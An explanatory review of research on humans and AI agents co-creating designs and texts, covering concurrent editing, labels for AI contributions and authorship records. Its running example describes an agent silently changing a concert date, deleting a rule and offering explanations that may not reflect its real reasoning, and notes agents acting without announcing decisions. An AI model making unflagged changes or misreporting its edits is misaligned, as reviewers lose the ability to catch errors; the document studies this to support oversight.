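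Seeing the agent's steps made designers want to intervene, but those whose edits the agent undid or misread stopped intervening while it worked. They could see problems but no longer had a safe way to correct them before the agent finished. Six designers were also reluctant to interrupt because of bad experiences with other agents.

For the second study, the researchers built an agent called CLEO. Before it starts a task, CLEO checks what the designer has changed since it last worked. During the task, it records its own actions and hers separately. It changes its plan only if her actions conflict with the plan or suggest she wants something different. If she enlarges the date while CLEO is spacing out the text, for example, it should keep the larger date and adjust the spacing around it. If she is working on something unrelated, it should leave that alone.

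The designer can also stop CLEO with a button, or call its name and give a new instruction. CLEO takes up the instruction in its next cycle of reasoning and acting, so a spoken correction doesn't stop a step that is already under way. A late correction is fine for the spacing of a headline, but an email could already have been sent.

Twelve designers with at least two years of professional experience used CLEO to complete a section of a portfolio page to match the rest, and to design a page for a start-up from scratch. On another day, the researchers showed them recordings of their work and asked why they had acted as they did. The latest version of the paper analyses 255 turns, up from 214 turns by ten designers in the first version. A "turn" is everything the agent does in response to one request, so a designer could do several things within a turn.

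| What the designer did during the agent's turn | Share of the 255 turns |
|---|---|
| Hands-off: left the agent alone and did something else | 69.41% |
| Observational: watched without intervening | 70.20% |
| Directive: gave spoken guidance or a new task | 26.67% |
| Concurrent: worked directly on the agent's unfinished output or pending tasks | 33.73% |
| Terminating: stopped the agent before it finished | 7.06% |

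The shares add up to more than 100% because many turns fall into several categories. Designers worked concurrently with the agent in five ways. They edited the same element as the agent, did one of its pending tasks themselves, or changed something to demonstrate what they wanted. They also copied parts of its output for their own use, or duplicated its unfinished work to develop a separate version.

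In 29.8% of the turns, designers were hands-off throughout, so they could not discover any mistakes by the agent until afterwards. Even with an agent built for simultaneous work, people quite often used the time to do something else. That freedom is much of the attraction of an agent, but it means that the option to intervene during a task doesn't guarantee that anyone is watching.

### Why designers stepped in, or didn't

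Son and colleagues identified six triggers that led designers from watching to acting.

| Trigger | What designers did next | Share of turns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's unfinished work gave them an idea | Concurrent work | 4.31% |
| They wanted to see or use a result sooner | Concurrent work | 14.51% |
| The work was ready for fine detail | Concurrent work | 9.80% |
| The agent had interpreted the task differently from what they meant | Concurrent work, direction or termination | 10.59% |
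| The quality of the agent's work dropped | Concurrent work, direction or termination | 15.29% |
| They thought of a new task for the agent | Direction or termination | 15.29% |

Only two of the six triggers, the misread task and the drop in quality, concern something going wrong, and together they occurred in at most about a quarter of the turns. Designers often joined in because they had an idea or wanted to get on with the next job. The 33.73% figure therefore measures how often people worked alongside the agent, not how often they corrected it. The figures also leave out errors nobody noticed, because the triggers come from what designers did and later said about it.

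Four factors affected how a designer responded to a trigger:

1. *What she knew about the agent's abilities.* Designers who didn't yet know whether it could do a task tended to keep watching, even when they saw a reason to step in, because they wanted to find out how well it would do.
2. *How important her own work was.* A designer with much more important work of her own left the agent alone. With work of similar importance she was more likely to give spoken guidance, and with no other work she was free to join in.
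3. *How she preferred to intervene.* Small adjustments to spacing were easier to make by hand than to describe, while a reference image was easier to explain in words. Designers who didn't know how to intervene stopped the agent.
4. *What she expected to happen.* She might expect the agent to succeed if she worked on the task with it, or to understand a spoken correction. If she thought it couldn't do the task at all, she stopped it.

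The researchers combined these findings into a decision model, which would work roughly as follows on the poster job. When the agent starts, the designer first considers whether she knows what it can do. If she doesn't, she watches, perhaps until it finishes. If she does, she weighs its task against her own work and either leaves it alone or keeps an eye on it. If something she sees while watching prompts her to act, she edits alongside the agent, gives it an instruction, stops it or lets it go on. Unless she stops it, she keeps returning to these choices until it finishes, so she may start watching an agent she had ignored earlier once her own work is done.

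The model allows for a designer who notices a problem and does nothing. Four of the 12 designers did this when they were busy with their own work and correcting the agent seemed like too much trouble. This matters for oversight because the interface had already shown them the problem and given them a way to fix it, so a clearer cursor wouldn't have helped. Making corrections easier might have helped, as might having the agent hold the questionable change until they had time to look at it.

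The model is a useful description, but nobody has tested it on new data. The researchers revised it until it accounted for the turns they had observed, so it should be expected to fit those turns. The designers explained their thinking in interviews on a later day, so their explanations may be tidier than their thinking was at the time.

Neither Figma study compared its setup with an alternative, such as the same agent with its steps hidden in the first study, or CLEO without edit tracking or in strict turns in the second. The differences between the two studies fit the idea that designers intervene more freely when an agent respects their edits. But the second study also had different participants and tasks, a stop button, and spoken instructions while the agent worked. The analysis classified what the designers did but did not measure how often CLEO interpreted them correctly. An agent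 that mistakes an unrelated edit for a correction could cause new errors, and a designer who trusted it to tell the difference might be slow to notice them.

### Fitting the timing to the step

Son and colleagues suggest several ways for an agent to adapt its timing. It could show every operation when the designer is supervising closely, and only larger milestones when she is busy elsewhere. She could drag its character to another part of the canvas to tell it to work there alone. If she is looking at the element the agent is working on and her cursor approaches it, the agent could finish its current operation and then pause, similar to how the robot Simon yielded to people. The researchers point out that watching for a long time doesn't by itself mean that someone wants to intervene. The studies didn't test these proposals.

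In the meantime, it makes sense to choose the timing according to how serious a mistake would be. While the agent is arranging text on the canvas, the designer can work alongside it, provided that she can see where it is working and the software keeps her edits separate from the agent's. If they get in each other's way, they lose a few minutes. But if the agent exports the poster while she is correcting the date, the client may get the old date. Both sides need to stop editing before the export so that the version she checks is the version the agent sends.

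## How can an interface show what kind of contribution the AI is making?

An interface can show who made a change, what type of change it was, and why the AI made it. People who write with an AI often want to know who made a change, because they lose track of which words are theirs. It is much less clear whether labels help them understand what the AI has done. Researchers have mainly asked people how much they enjoyed working with an AI and how much the result felt like their own, which doesn't show whether they would have noticed an error such as a wrong date.

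### Who, what and why in one paragraph

Suppose the client also wants a short text about the concert for the venue's website. The designer writes:

> The Harbour Quartet plays at the Corn Hall on Saturday 15 May. Doors open at 7 pm and tickets cost £12. Under-16s must come with an adult.

She asks the agent to make it livelier, and it returns this:

> Join the Harbour Quartet at the Corn Hall on Sunday 16 May for an evening of new music. Doors open at 7 pm and tickets cost £12.

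The agent has written a new opening and added a phrase about new music, as she might have expected. It has also moved the concert to the next day and removed the rule about children. Each kind of label would help her with a different part of the problem.

| Label | What the designer sees | What it helps her do |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The agent's words underlined, with the agent's name beside them | Find the words she didn't write |
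| What | "Reworded: opening", "Added: new music", "Changed a fact: date", "Removed: age rule" | Decide what to check first |
| Why | "Changed the date to match the client's brief of 2 March" | Check whether the reason is a good one |

A label showing who wrote what is the easiest to get right, because the software can log each edit as it happens. But underlining the agent's words doesn't show deleted sentences, so the designer also needs to see the removed text, for example with a line through it. Authorship becomes less clear as the designer and the agent rework each other's sentences. If the designer rewrites half of the agent's opening sentence, the interface needs a rule for whose sentence it is now.

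Good "what" labels are harder to choose. COFI's four contribution types (create new, extend, transform and refine) come from creative work, and none covers removing something. The new date would probably count as "refine", since it adjusts a detail in an existing sentence, and a designer who sees "refined" beside a sentence may well skip it. For practical text, labels that separate changes of wording from changes of fact would be more useful. Simple rules can detect altered dates and prices, but telling a rewording from a change of meaning takes more judgement, and if a language model does the sorting, some labels will be wrong.

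A "why" label can save the designer a lot of time if it points to something she can check. If it names the brief of 2 March, she can open that brief and see that the client changed the date later. A label such as "Changed for clarity" gives her nothing to check. The stated reason may also not be the real one, because a language model can produce a sensible explanation that has little to do with how it arrived at the edit. She should therefore treat the reason as a lead, not as evidence that the change is correct.

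### What an AI partner can communicate, and when

Rezwana and Ford (2025), in *Human-Centered AI Communication in Co-Creativity*, propose a framework, FAICO, for designing what an AI partner tells people. They based it mainly on 107 papers they selected from 1,196 search results in a database of computing research. Like COFI, FAICO doesn't count changes to the shared product as communication.

The framework has five components:

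- *Type* is the purpose of a message. An explanation gives the causes behind the AI's output, feedback assesses a contribution or an idea, and a suggestion recommends an alternative.
- *Response mode* is whether the AI speaks up by itself (proactive) or only when someone prompts it (reactive).
- *Timing* is whether it communicates during the shared work or outside it, for example through a notification.
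- *Modality* is the channel, such as text or speech.
- *Tone* includes politeness, warmth, friendliness and fit with the person's culture.

*Improving User Experience with FAICO* (Rezwana and Ford, 2025), a shorter paper on the framework, adds a sixth component, the amount of detail in an explanation.

In this framework, a "why" label is an explanation. "Who" and "what" labels don't clearly fit, because a plain record that the agent changed the date is not an explanation, an assessment or a suggestion. This is a significant gap for oversight, because the designer needs to know about the change before the other messages are useful to her.

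The research behind FAICO also suggests that explanations can do harm. Rezwana and Ford report that clear reasoning makes people trust an AI more, but that too much trust can lead them to over-rely on it and make less accurate decisions. Human-like behaviour, such as a chatbot that hesitates, can make this worse. Admitting uncertainty can reduce trust, which is useful to a designer checking a concert date, who ought to trust the agent's choice less if it found two different dates in the client's files. The maker of a commercial product might still see the loss of trust as a drawback.

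Several studies found that unprompted messages from an AI annoyed people, particularly when the messages interrupted creative work, but there is also evidence that such messages make people more critical of the AI's output. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to flag a changed date without being asked, but to explain its choice of adjectives only if someone asks.

Rezwana and Ford also discussed the framework with two focus groups, and analysed the comments of 12 people with experience in AI, design or human-computer interaction. Participants found it useful as a checklist. They wanted short, simple messages, and one worried that explaining every decision would overwhelm the user with new information. Another wanted to highlight part of a text and ask for feedback on that part alone. This would also work well for explanations of the AI's changes, since the designer could select the new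 date and ask about it without reading the reasons for every minor edit.

FAICO is a good list of design choices, but Rezwana and Ford acknowledge that it lacks empirical validation. Its stated aim is to improve the user's experience, and an AI that is pleasant to work with may still be difficult to supervise.

### Two earlier drawing experiments

An experiment that predates today's language models provides some support for giving explanations only on request. Oh et al. (2018), in *I Lead, You Help but Only with Enough Details*, built DuetDraw, a program in which a person and an AI draw pictures together. Thirty people completed drawing tasks while thinking aloud, then answered surveys and were interviewed. They were significantly more content when the program gave detailed instructions. They always wanted to lead, and they wanted the AI to explain its intentions only when they chose to hear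 them.

However, people can ask for an explanation only if they know there is something to explain. The designer won't ask why the date changed if she hasn't noticed that it did. This is a good reason to show "who" and "what" labels by default, even if users have to click to see the "why".

Participants rated DuetDraw's AI fairly low for how predictable, controllable and comprehensible it was, but they still enjoyed drawing with it. Enjoyment is therefore poor evidence that people understand what an AI is doing. Rezwana and Ford add that people liked the AI's unpredictability, which is plausible for a drawing program, but few clients would want an AI to be unpredictable about a concert date.

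Rezwana and Maher (2022), in *Understanding User Perceptions, Collaborative Experience and User Engagement*, tested the effect of having an AI drawing partner talk to its user. Their program, Creative PenPal, showed people sketches to inspire their designs. In the basic version, participants pressed buttons to request different kinds of sketch. In the other, a cartoon pencil introduced itself in speech and text, asked whether they liked each sketch, and looked happy or sad depending on the answer. It apologised for sketches they disliked and congratulated them at the end.

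All 38 participants used both versions, and half started with each version. They had to design a shopping cart for elderly people and a chair for gamers, using at least three of PenPal's sketches each time. Neither version contained a working AI. The software chose two kinds of sketch at random from a collection, and a hidden researcher chose the third kind, which had to resemble the participant's own drawing. Rezwana and Maher did this to keep the partner's ability the same in both versions.

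On a questionnaire about support for creativity, the talking version scored an average of 80.9 out of 100 and the basic version 73.1 (p = 0.021). Of the questionnaire's six factors, only collaboration differed significantly on its own, with 14.7 out of 20 for the talking version and 11.4 for the basic one (p = 0.002). Rezwana and Maher had rewritten the two statements for this factor. One was about whether communication with the AI was good, and the other about whether the AI felt more like a partner than a tool. A version that talked to people would be expected to score higher on both.

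In interviews, 26 participants preferred the talking version, 11 preferred the basic one, and one had no preference. Nine of the 11 liked the basic version because it was faster. Participants described the talking version as smarter, more helpful and more reliable. One found it "more in sync with my thoughts", although it was no better at choosing sketches.

Rezwana and Maher warn that people may rely too much on an AI that communicates like this, or reveal information they didn't mean to share. They didn't measure either problem, but their interviews suggest how the first could happen. If a friendly voice can make an AI partner seem more reliable without improving its work, a friendly "why" label could make a wrong date seem more reliable too.

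The talking version added a voice, a face, praise and requests for feedback all at once, so the experiment can't show which feature made the difference. Rezwana and Maher also acknowledge that the design task paired with each version may have affected the results. PenPal sketched on a separate canvas and never changed the participant's drawing, so neither version had such changes to label.

### Losing track of the AI's edits

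In an ordinary chat window, people can usually tell who wrote what because the AI's text appears in the AI's messages. A shared editor removes that separation. In *Beyond chat* (2025), Ocampo, Bown and Grace expected such an editor to involve people more in the writing. They ran two studies of an editor with a chat window beside it, but only the first compared it with chat alone.

That study took place at a museum in Sydney in 2023. Eleven visitors wrote a short science-fiction story using the editor and chat, and 12 used chat alone. Both versions ran on GPT-3.5. People with the editor reported that more of the story was in their own words and that they felt more immersed in writing it, while those with chat alone agreed more strongly that the AI had done most of the work. One chat user compared the process to giving someone a cake recipe and letting them bake it. People with the editor more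 often wrote something themselves and then asked the AI to improve or expand it.

The comments fit the idea that an editor gets people more involved, but none of the differences in the ratings was statistically significant. With groups of 11 and 12 people, differences this large could easily occur by chance. The results also depend on people's own impressions of how much they contributed.

The second study, in 2024, had 25 people write online with an improved editor that ran on GPT-4o. Twenty described the experience as highly enjoyable. But some had trouble finding the AI's edits. One wasn't sure at the end which parts were theirs. Another had to read slowly through the text to find the changes and asked for highlighting. A third had asked the AI to check their grammar and wanted a list of its corrections to double-check.

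Improvements to the editor may have contributed to this problem. The 2023 program had to replace the whole text even to make a small correction, whereas the newer one could change a single word. Precise edits are generally better for the writer, who keeps more of the original, but they are easier to miss. A designer who receives a completely new text knows to read all of it, but if the agent changes only "15" to "16", she may assume she has already read that sentence.

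Another participant suggested a history of contributions and a button to revert the AI's changes. The editor already had an undo button, which someone else enjoyed using to go back through earlier versions, but its purpose evidently wasn't clear enough. A history is of little help to people who don't know it exists, and even those who open it may struggle if it stores whole versions without marking the differences.

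The participants who praised the tool and asked for clearer attribution also said they had done most of the work themselves. Two people who said the AI had done most of the work thought the shared editor made no difference. This makes sense, because if the AI has written nearly everything, labels showing who wrote what will underline nearly the whole page. People who delegate most of the writing would probably get more from labels that mark facts to check, or changes since they last read the text.

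### Feeling like the author

Two more recent studies tested features that could affect how people see their own contribution and the AI's. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) asked 176 people to write three texts of at least 200 words each: an email without AI, a proposal with an AI that could suggest the next sentence, and a cover letter with similar suggestions from "Emma", an AI that the program presented as a style coach. Half the participants supplied a sample of their writing, and the AI (GPT-4o) tried to match its style.

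| Outcome | Proposal with AI suggestions, compared with email | Cover letter with "Emma", compared with email | Effect of matching the writer's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of ownership (7-point scale) | 1.03 lower | 0.85 lower | 0.43 higher |
| Workload (7-point scale) | 0.88 lower | 0.91 lower | No significant effect |
| Text quality (7-point scale) | 0.28 lower | No significant difference | No significant effect |
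| Share of the text from the AI | About 31% | About 28% | 5 percentage points higher |

Each kind of help was paired with a different writing task, so the tasks may explain some of the differences in the first two columns. The evidence for the effect of matching style is stronger because participants were randomly assigned to receive it.

When the AI imitated people's style, they accepted more of its text and also felt that the result was more their own. A stronger sense of ownership can therefore go together with a larger contribution from the AI, which makes it hard to use ownership as a sign of good supervision. This may still be a good outcome for a writer who wants help with a cover letter. Matching the writer's style probably also makes a "who" label more necessary, because odd phrasing no longer reveals which sentences the AI wrote.

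The editor had a simple "who" label. Suggestions appeared in grey, and the writer could accept them or keep typing. Accepted text turned black like the rest. Zhang and colleagues recommend marking AI text this way while the writer decides whether to accept it. They acknowledge that their study didn't test whether the marking helped, because everyone who received suggestions saw the same grey text.

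The grey colour also disappears too early to help with later checks. While a suggestion is grey, the writer is deciding whether one sentence sounds right. When she rereads the whole text and finds that two sentences give different dates, she can no longer see which of them came from the AI. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future tools could keep a faint mark on AI text, show the AI's share of the draft, and list human edits and accepted suggestions separately in the history, but they didn't build or test these features.

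Giving people control over when the AI contributes doesn't guarantee a sense of ownership. In *Reflecting on Creative-Boundaries with an AI Co-Doodler* (2026), people could decide when to ask an AI to add to their drawing. One participant thought it was cool when the AI contributed more, but said the drawing didn't really feel like theirs, even after adding to it themselves.

*Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'* (Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor, 2025) studied how an interface's look affects people's sense of control and ownership. Eighteen writers, half of them professionals, each used one of three programs for 15 minutes and then gave an interview. One program resembled a chat with a robot called Wordsworth. The second resembled a tool, with menus for tone and style and sliders for creativity and verbosity. The third had a single sparkling button called Magic Quill. All three did nearly the same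 thing, asking GPT-3.5 for another paragraph of the story.

The menus and sliders in the second program had no effect on the text, but some writers who used them still felt more in control. One said that being able to adjust the settings made people more confident in the tool, while another noticed halfway through that the sliders didn't seem to do much. Sterz and colleagues would call these controls pseudo-options. Carrera and colleagues suggest that a weak link between controls and output needn't spoil the experience, because writers may treat the program as something to experiment with. That may be fine for a story, but a designer who sets a slider to "keep my facts" and then stops checking them is worse off than one with no slider.

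The interviewees also disagreed about what counts as a contribution. Non-professionals tended to base their sense of ownership on ideas, and professionals on style and wording. Some writers said they would have to put in a lot of effort before they considered a text theirs. People who used the chat-like program placed more weight on ideas, even though the program couldn't discuss ideas with them.

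A "who" label that shows only who typed the words therefore leaves out part of what people mean by authorship. If the designer told the agent to mention new music, the label would attribute the phrase to the agent, even though the idea was hers. For catching errors, though, knowing who typed the words matters more than knowing whose idea it was, because the agent can introduce a mistake while carrying out her idea.

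### Do labels improve understanding?

None of these studies tested whether people with labels understood the AI's changes better than people without them.

| Study | What differed between versions | What the researchers measured | Did they test understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh et al. | Level of detail in the AI's instructions | Satisfaction and ratings of the AI | Only through people's own ratings |
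| Rezwana and Maher | Whether the AI talked to people | Engagement, collaboration and preference | No |
| Ocampo and colleagues, first study | Editor with chat, or chat alone | Involvement, enjoyment and perceived roles | No |
| Ocampo and colleagues, second study | Nothing | Comments and ratings of each side's share of the work | No, but some people reported trouble finding the AI's edits |
| Zhang and colleagues | Kind of AI help, and whether it matched the writer's style | Ownership, workload, text quality and writing behaviour | No |
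| Carrera and colleagues | Look of the interface | Views on control and ownership | No, but some people thought that dummy controls worked |

The closest evidence on labels comes from a 2024 study by Hoque and colleagues, summarised by Carrera and colleagues, of a system that tracked where each piece of text came from. The study found that this information increased writers' sense of agency and ownership by prompting them to think about what the AI had contributed. This is encouraging because people who think about the AI's contribution may also check it more carefully. But writers can feel more agency without having an accurate account of what changed.

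The evidence for "what" labels is even weaker. None of the studies in the table varied only the labels for the type of change. The complaints in Ocampo and colleagues' second study support showing people where the AI's edits are, but they don't establish that a word such as "refined" or "extended" would also help.

An experiment could separate these effects by giving everyone the same edited text. One group would see the agent's changes marked, a second would also see the type of each change, and a third would see no labels. All participants would then list what the agent had changed and say whether the meaning was still the same. Some labels should be deliberately wrong, such as "reworded" beside a new date, because people may read less carefully when a label makes a change seem harmless. If they do, a usually accurate label for the type of change could be worse than no label when it is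 wrong.

Until there is better evidence, it makes sense for interfaces to mark every addition and deletion by the agent and to keep the marks until the person has reviewed them. The software can produce these marks by comparing two versions of the text, without relying on the agent's description. It also makes sense to mark changes to dates, prices and names separately, and to explain a change only when someone asks. In the website text, the designer would then see the new date and the deleted age rule even if the agent had described the whole job as "made the text livelier".

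## Do records of who did what give readers a true picture?

A record of who did what can be accurate and still mislead readers. In one experiment, people judged the AI's part in the same news article differently depending on the layout of the record. Records also lose information when people edit or copy a text. People's own accounts of how they worked with an AI aren't a reliable substitute.

The labels in a text editor help the person doing the work. Once the designer sends the concert text to the venue, people who didn't see her make it have to judge it. The venue's web editor wants to know which facts to check. If the wrong date gets onto the website and someone complains, an auditor will want to know who introduced it.

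### Four ways to tell readers about the AI's part

Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, looked for ways to show news readers how a journalist and an AI had shared the work. They began with three design sessions for ten people: five design students, three design researchers and two experts in human-computer interaction. The team left journalists out to focus on communication with readers rather than newsroom routines. The sessions produced 69 distinct ideas, 29 static and 40 interactive. Some showed proportions, such as with a bar chart or a percentage, and others showed the steps of the work. The team turned four ideas into working displays.

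| Display | What readers saw | How it did in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Text notice | A short text naming the AI model and describing what it and the journalist did | Worst at conveying the steps of the work; most often ranked last |
| Role-based timeline | Icons of a person and a robot in sequence, with an explanation under them | Clearer than the text notice and the chatbot |
| Task-based timeline | Icons for five stages of making an article, with a sparkle where the AI took part and details on hovering | Most often ranked first |
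| Chatbot | A menu of set questions about the AI model and each side's work | Most detailed, but hardest to understand and worst at giving an overview |

Thirty-two people aged 22 to 72 then tested the displays on two low-stakes BBC articles, each in two versions. For the mainly human version, ChatGPT wrote a headline for the original article and made small changes to its style. For the mainly AI version, ChatGPT received only the headline and wrote a 400-word article from it. Each participant saw all four texts with all four displays, in 16 trials. In each trial, they read the article before the display appeared underneath. They then rated how far the article was the work of a human or an AI, how large a role the AI had in tasks such as fact-checking, and how clear and informative the display was. The researchers also tracked eye movements, with usable data from 20 participants, and interviewed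 everyone at the end.

With every display, participants could mostly tell the mainly human articles from the mainly AI ones. But the role-based timeline made the AI's part in the mainly human articles seem larger. With this timeline, the odds of an answer nearer the AI end of the scale were 3.5 to 5 times as high as with each of the other displays. The timeline also made participants think the AI had done more of the fact-checking in both kinds of article.

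With the mainly AI articles, the task-based timeline shifted answers towards human involvement. The odds of an answer nearer the AI end were 2.9 times as high with the text notice as with the task-based timeline, and 2.6 times as high with the chatbot. This result is less secure because the confidence intervals for both ratios include 1 (no difference), although the reported p-values are below 0.05. The two timelines didn't differ significantly on these articles.

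The text notice conveyed the least about how the work was done, and one participant thought it looked like a legal disclaimer, but it didn't produce either of these shifts. The role-based timeline, which people found clearer than the notice, gave them a less accurate idea of the mainly human articles. Participants didn't notice the problem, and rated all four displays similarly on how well they conveyed who had contributed what. A publisher that tests labels by asking readers whether they are clear could easily choose a misleading one.

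The displays in the experiment differed in detail as well as layout, so layout may not explain all of the differences in the results. Participants also saw each text four times and could remember earlier displays, which probably made the differences smaller than they would be for someone reading an article once.

### Why grouping by person or by task matters

Suppose the designer writes the whole concert text and the agent adds a headline. A role-based timeline shows one person and one robot, which looks like an even split. A task-based timeline divided into idea, research, writing, editing and publishing shows the agent at only one of the five stages.

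Now suppose the agent writes the whole text from a headline the designer gave it. The role-based timeline again shows one person and one robot. The task-based timeline marks the agent only at the writing stage, so the designer, who wrote none of the text, seems to have done four fifths of the work.

Both timelines are accurate, but a reader who counts icons will misjudge the shares because every icon is the same size, whether it stands for a headline or a whole article. This would explain why the role-based timeline exaggerated the AI's part in mainly human articles. It would also explain why the two timelines gave similar results for mainly AI articles, since both make the human's part look bigger than it was. One participant said that the role-based timeline seemed to show a half-and-half split until you read the text.

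Kusters and colleagues suggest that the displays drew attention to different aspects of the information, but didn't test why the shifts occurred. Nine participants overlooked the hover feature of the task-based timeline, so some may have judged the articles from the icons alone. Printing the amount of work beside each icon, such as "headline, 8 of 60 words", would be an obvious improvement because nobody would have to hover to find it.

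### How much credit people think an AI deserves

Readers may also disagree about what the AI's contribution is worth. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) surveyed 155 employees of a large technology company. Participants imagined writing a text at work with a partner. The partner was an AI for 77 of them and a colleague for the other 78. For each of 18 contributions, they chose how to divide the credit. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −3 (the participant is the sole author) to +3 (the partner is the sole author).

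| What the partner did | Score for an AI | Score for a colleague | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 | Yes |
| Found outdated or incorrect facts to correct | −1.95 | −1.72 | No |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 | No |
| Wrote about half of the text | −0.67 | −0.16 | Yes |
| Wrote all of the text | 2.05 | 2.70 | Yes |

Participants usually gave the AI less credit than a human colleague for the same contribution. They explained that a person starts the work, writes the prompts and is responsible for the result. They also gave more credit for changes to content than for changes to form, and more to an AI that wrote a complete text unprompted than to one that did so on request. He et al. conclude that a simple statement that someone used AI leaves out too much.

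These were opinions about imaginary cases, and almost a third of the participants developed, designed or studied generative AI at work. The survey is still a reason for caution about records that people write by hand, because someone who thinks an AI deserves little credit for half a text may see little reason to mention it. He and colleagues cite an earlier study by Draxler and colleagues, in which people were less likely to declare help from an AI than from another person.

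Credit is also a poor guide to what a reviewer should check. Most participants would give an AI no more than an acknowledgement for correcting a fact. But if the agent's correction puts the concert on the wrong day, that one change matters more to the venue than all the new sentences about the music.

### How records lose information

Software could avoid the problem of selective memory by logging each change, but many products don't do this well. *Exploring Industry Practices and Perspectives on AI Attribution in Co-Creative Use Cases*, by He and Do, reports interviews with 12 people who develop or manage AI products at one multinational company. The products included coding assistants, a tool for creating courses and a tool for managing data. Three interviewees said their tools didn't label the AI's contributions at all.

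Several sources described practical obstacles to labeling who wrote what. Users of the course tool can edit anything, and its developers saw no good way to keep track of the edits. Text also moves between programs, and the label may not move with it. One chatbot's developers let users copy its text without a watermark so that users wouldn't have to remove the watermark themselves. A coding assistant tagged every piece of AI code, even single lines, and the tags took up so much space that they irritated people.

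In the data-management tool, a label can disappear just when a reviewer needs it. Coloured tags mark the entries that the AI filled in, but a tag vanishes as soon as a user edits the entry, even if the user only corrects a punctuation mark. The team reasons that people take ownership of what they have reviewed. If the concert text worked this way, the designer could remove the only sign that the agent had written the date by adding a comma after "Sunday 16 May". Later readers never see the tags at all, because they are visible only to the people drafting the data.

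Even a complete log wouldn't show how much each side contributed. One interviewee described connecting the ideas himself and using AI to put them into words: "100% of the text is AI, but the thoughts are mine." The researchers He and Do suggest combining automatic tracking with people's own judgement of what mattered. This is reasonable for dividing credit, but a reviewer looking for errors also needs to see the changes the author considered unimportant.

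### Can people describe their own part accurately?

When there is no log, a reviewer has to ask the person who did the work. In *Who's driving?*, Vintar, Brglez and colleagues tested how far such accounts can be trusted, using 125 interviews with creative professionals, published by the AI company Anthropic. Some interviewees gave the impression that they had handed a large part of their creative work to AI. But when the interviewer asked who drove the creative decisions, the most common answer was that the human was in full control.

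The researchers first compared the wording in different parts of each interview. Phrases about using AI were most common when people described their process, and phrases about human decisions were more common when people said who was in charge. Nine experienced creative professionals then judged 120 of the interviews without seeing the answers about who was in charge. On average, they scored the AI's contribution at 32.4 for ideas and 24.2 for authorship, with higher scores meaning a larger contribution. A quarter of the interviews scored 40 or more for authorship.

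Vintar and colleagues describe the gap as a form of self-deception, but say their results only "weakly support" the idea that people often underestimate the AI's part. Even "weakly support" may be too strong, because the interviewer asked how AI fitted into people's work in one part and who made the decisions in another. People's wording would have differed between the two parts even if everyone had answered accurately. Each creative field also had only one judge, and the design judge gave every AI an authorship score of 0 because an AI can't legally be an author.

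One photographer used AI in Photoshop to add red tape and an embroidered heart to a picture of a dress. The judge scored the AI at 90 for both ideas and authorship, while the photographer claimed to drive the creative decisions most of the time. But the client came up with the tape and the heart, and the photographer adjusted the prompts until the result was right. The AI may have produced most of the edit while people made most of the decisions. A reviewer should ask separately who did the work and who decided what it should be.

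### Tracing decisions through a conversation

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents CoTrace, a system built to answer the second of these questions from the log of a conversation. It divides the goal of the work into requirements that a text either meets or doesn't, such as "at most 50 words". It then estimates how much each side influenced each requirement.

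Suppose the designer tells the agent she is going to write a text of at most 50 words about the concert for the website. The agent asks whether children can come without an adult. She replies that they can't, and that the text must say under-16s need an adult. The agent answers that the first sentence must then give the time the doors open, so parents can plan. She closes the chat and writes the whole text herself, following all three requirements.

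CoTrace would process this conversation in four stages:

1. A language model splits the messages into single actions, such as asking a question or setting a limit. It marks each as shaping the goal, carrying out the work or neither.
2. The model extracts the requirements and notes which action created each one. It also tracks later revisions and deletions.
3. The software looks for earlier turns with a similar meaning to the one that created the requirement, and the model judges whether the actions in them influenced it. A direct influence scores 4 or 5 and an implicit one, such as a question that prompts a requirement, scores 1 to 3. Actions in the turn that created the requirement score 5.
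4. The software adds up the scores for each side.

The scores for shaping the goal might look like this:

| Requirement | How it arose | Designer | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 50 words | The designer set it | 5 | 0 |
| Say that under-16s need an adult | The designer set it after the agent's question | 5 | 3 |
| Give the door time in the first sentence | The agent set it after the designer's answer | 2 | 5 |
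| Total | | 12 | 8 |

The agent has 8 of the 20 points, or 40% of the influence on the requirements. A label on the final text would credit the designer with every word and leave out the agent's influence. But the percentage is only an estimate. If the model had scored the agent's question 1 instead of 3, the agent's share would have been 33%.

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations between people and chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The chatbots accounted for 11–26% of the influence on goals, depending on the task, and did nearly all the work of carrying them out. They rarely set the overall goal but contributed more of the detailed requirements, especially in technical tasks. In data analysis, they eventually created more requirements than the users. Vague instructions probably increase the chatbot's influence. In simulations where one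 model played the user, the chatbot's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user could give vague directions.

Ten people also examined CoTrace's analysis of their own travel planning with a chatbot, and nine noticed something new about the collaboration. One said, "although I agree with the final outputs, I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Participants lowered their rating of their own part in carrying out the work by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Their views on who had shaped the goals moved in both directions, and on average they rated the chatbot's part in this slightly lower, so the analysis did not simply lead them to give the AI more credit. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have adjusted their answers to match the scores on the screen.

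CoTrace counts only requirements that someone states in the conversation, which is a serious gap for anyone supervising an agent. If the agent silently changes "15 May" to "16 May", the analysis may miss it because the new date is part of the text, not a requirement. This gap may also affect the comparison between agents and chatbots. In data analysis, chatbots created 47% of the requirements, compared with 6% for agents on the platform that Shao and colleagues built. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that agents show less initiative in shaping goals. But an agent that acts without announcing its plans can make just as many decisions and leave fewer in the log. In simulations, agents that had to send a message before each action contributed 43% of the requirements, compared with 25% for agents that could act without one.

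### What a reviewer needs from a record

The venue's web editor first needs a log that the software makes during the work. It should record the exact changes, including deletions, and stay intact and attached to the text through later edits and moves. An entry such as "Agent changed 15 May to 16 May; designer later added a comma" would still lead the editor to the date. The record should also show how much each side did at each stage, so that a new headline doesn't look as important as a new article.

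If a conversation led to the change, the entry should link to that conversation. The editor could then see whether the designer asked for the new date, the agent proposed it, or nobody mentioned it. A score like CoTrace's can help her find the relevant part of a long conversation, but she should read that part before blaming anyone.

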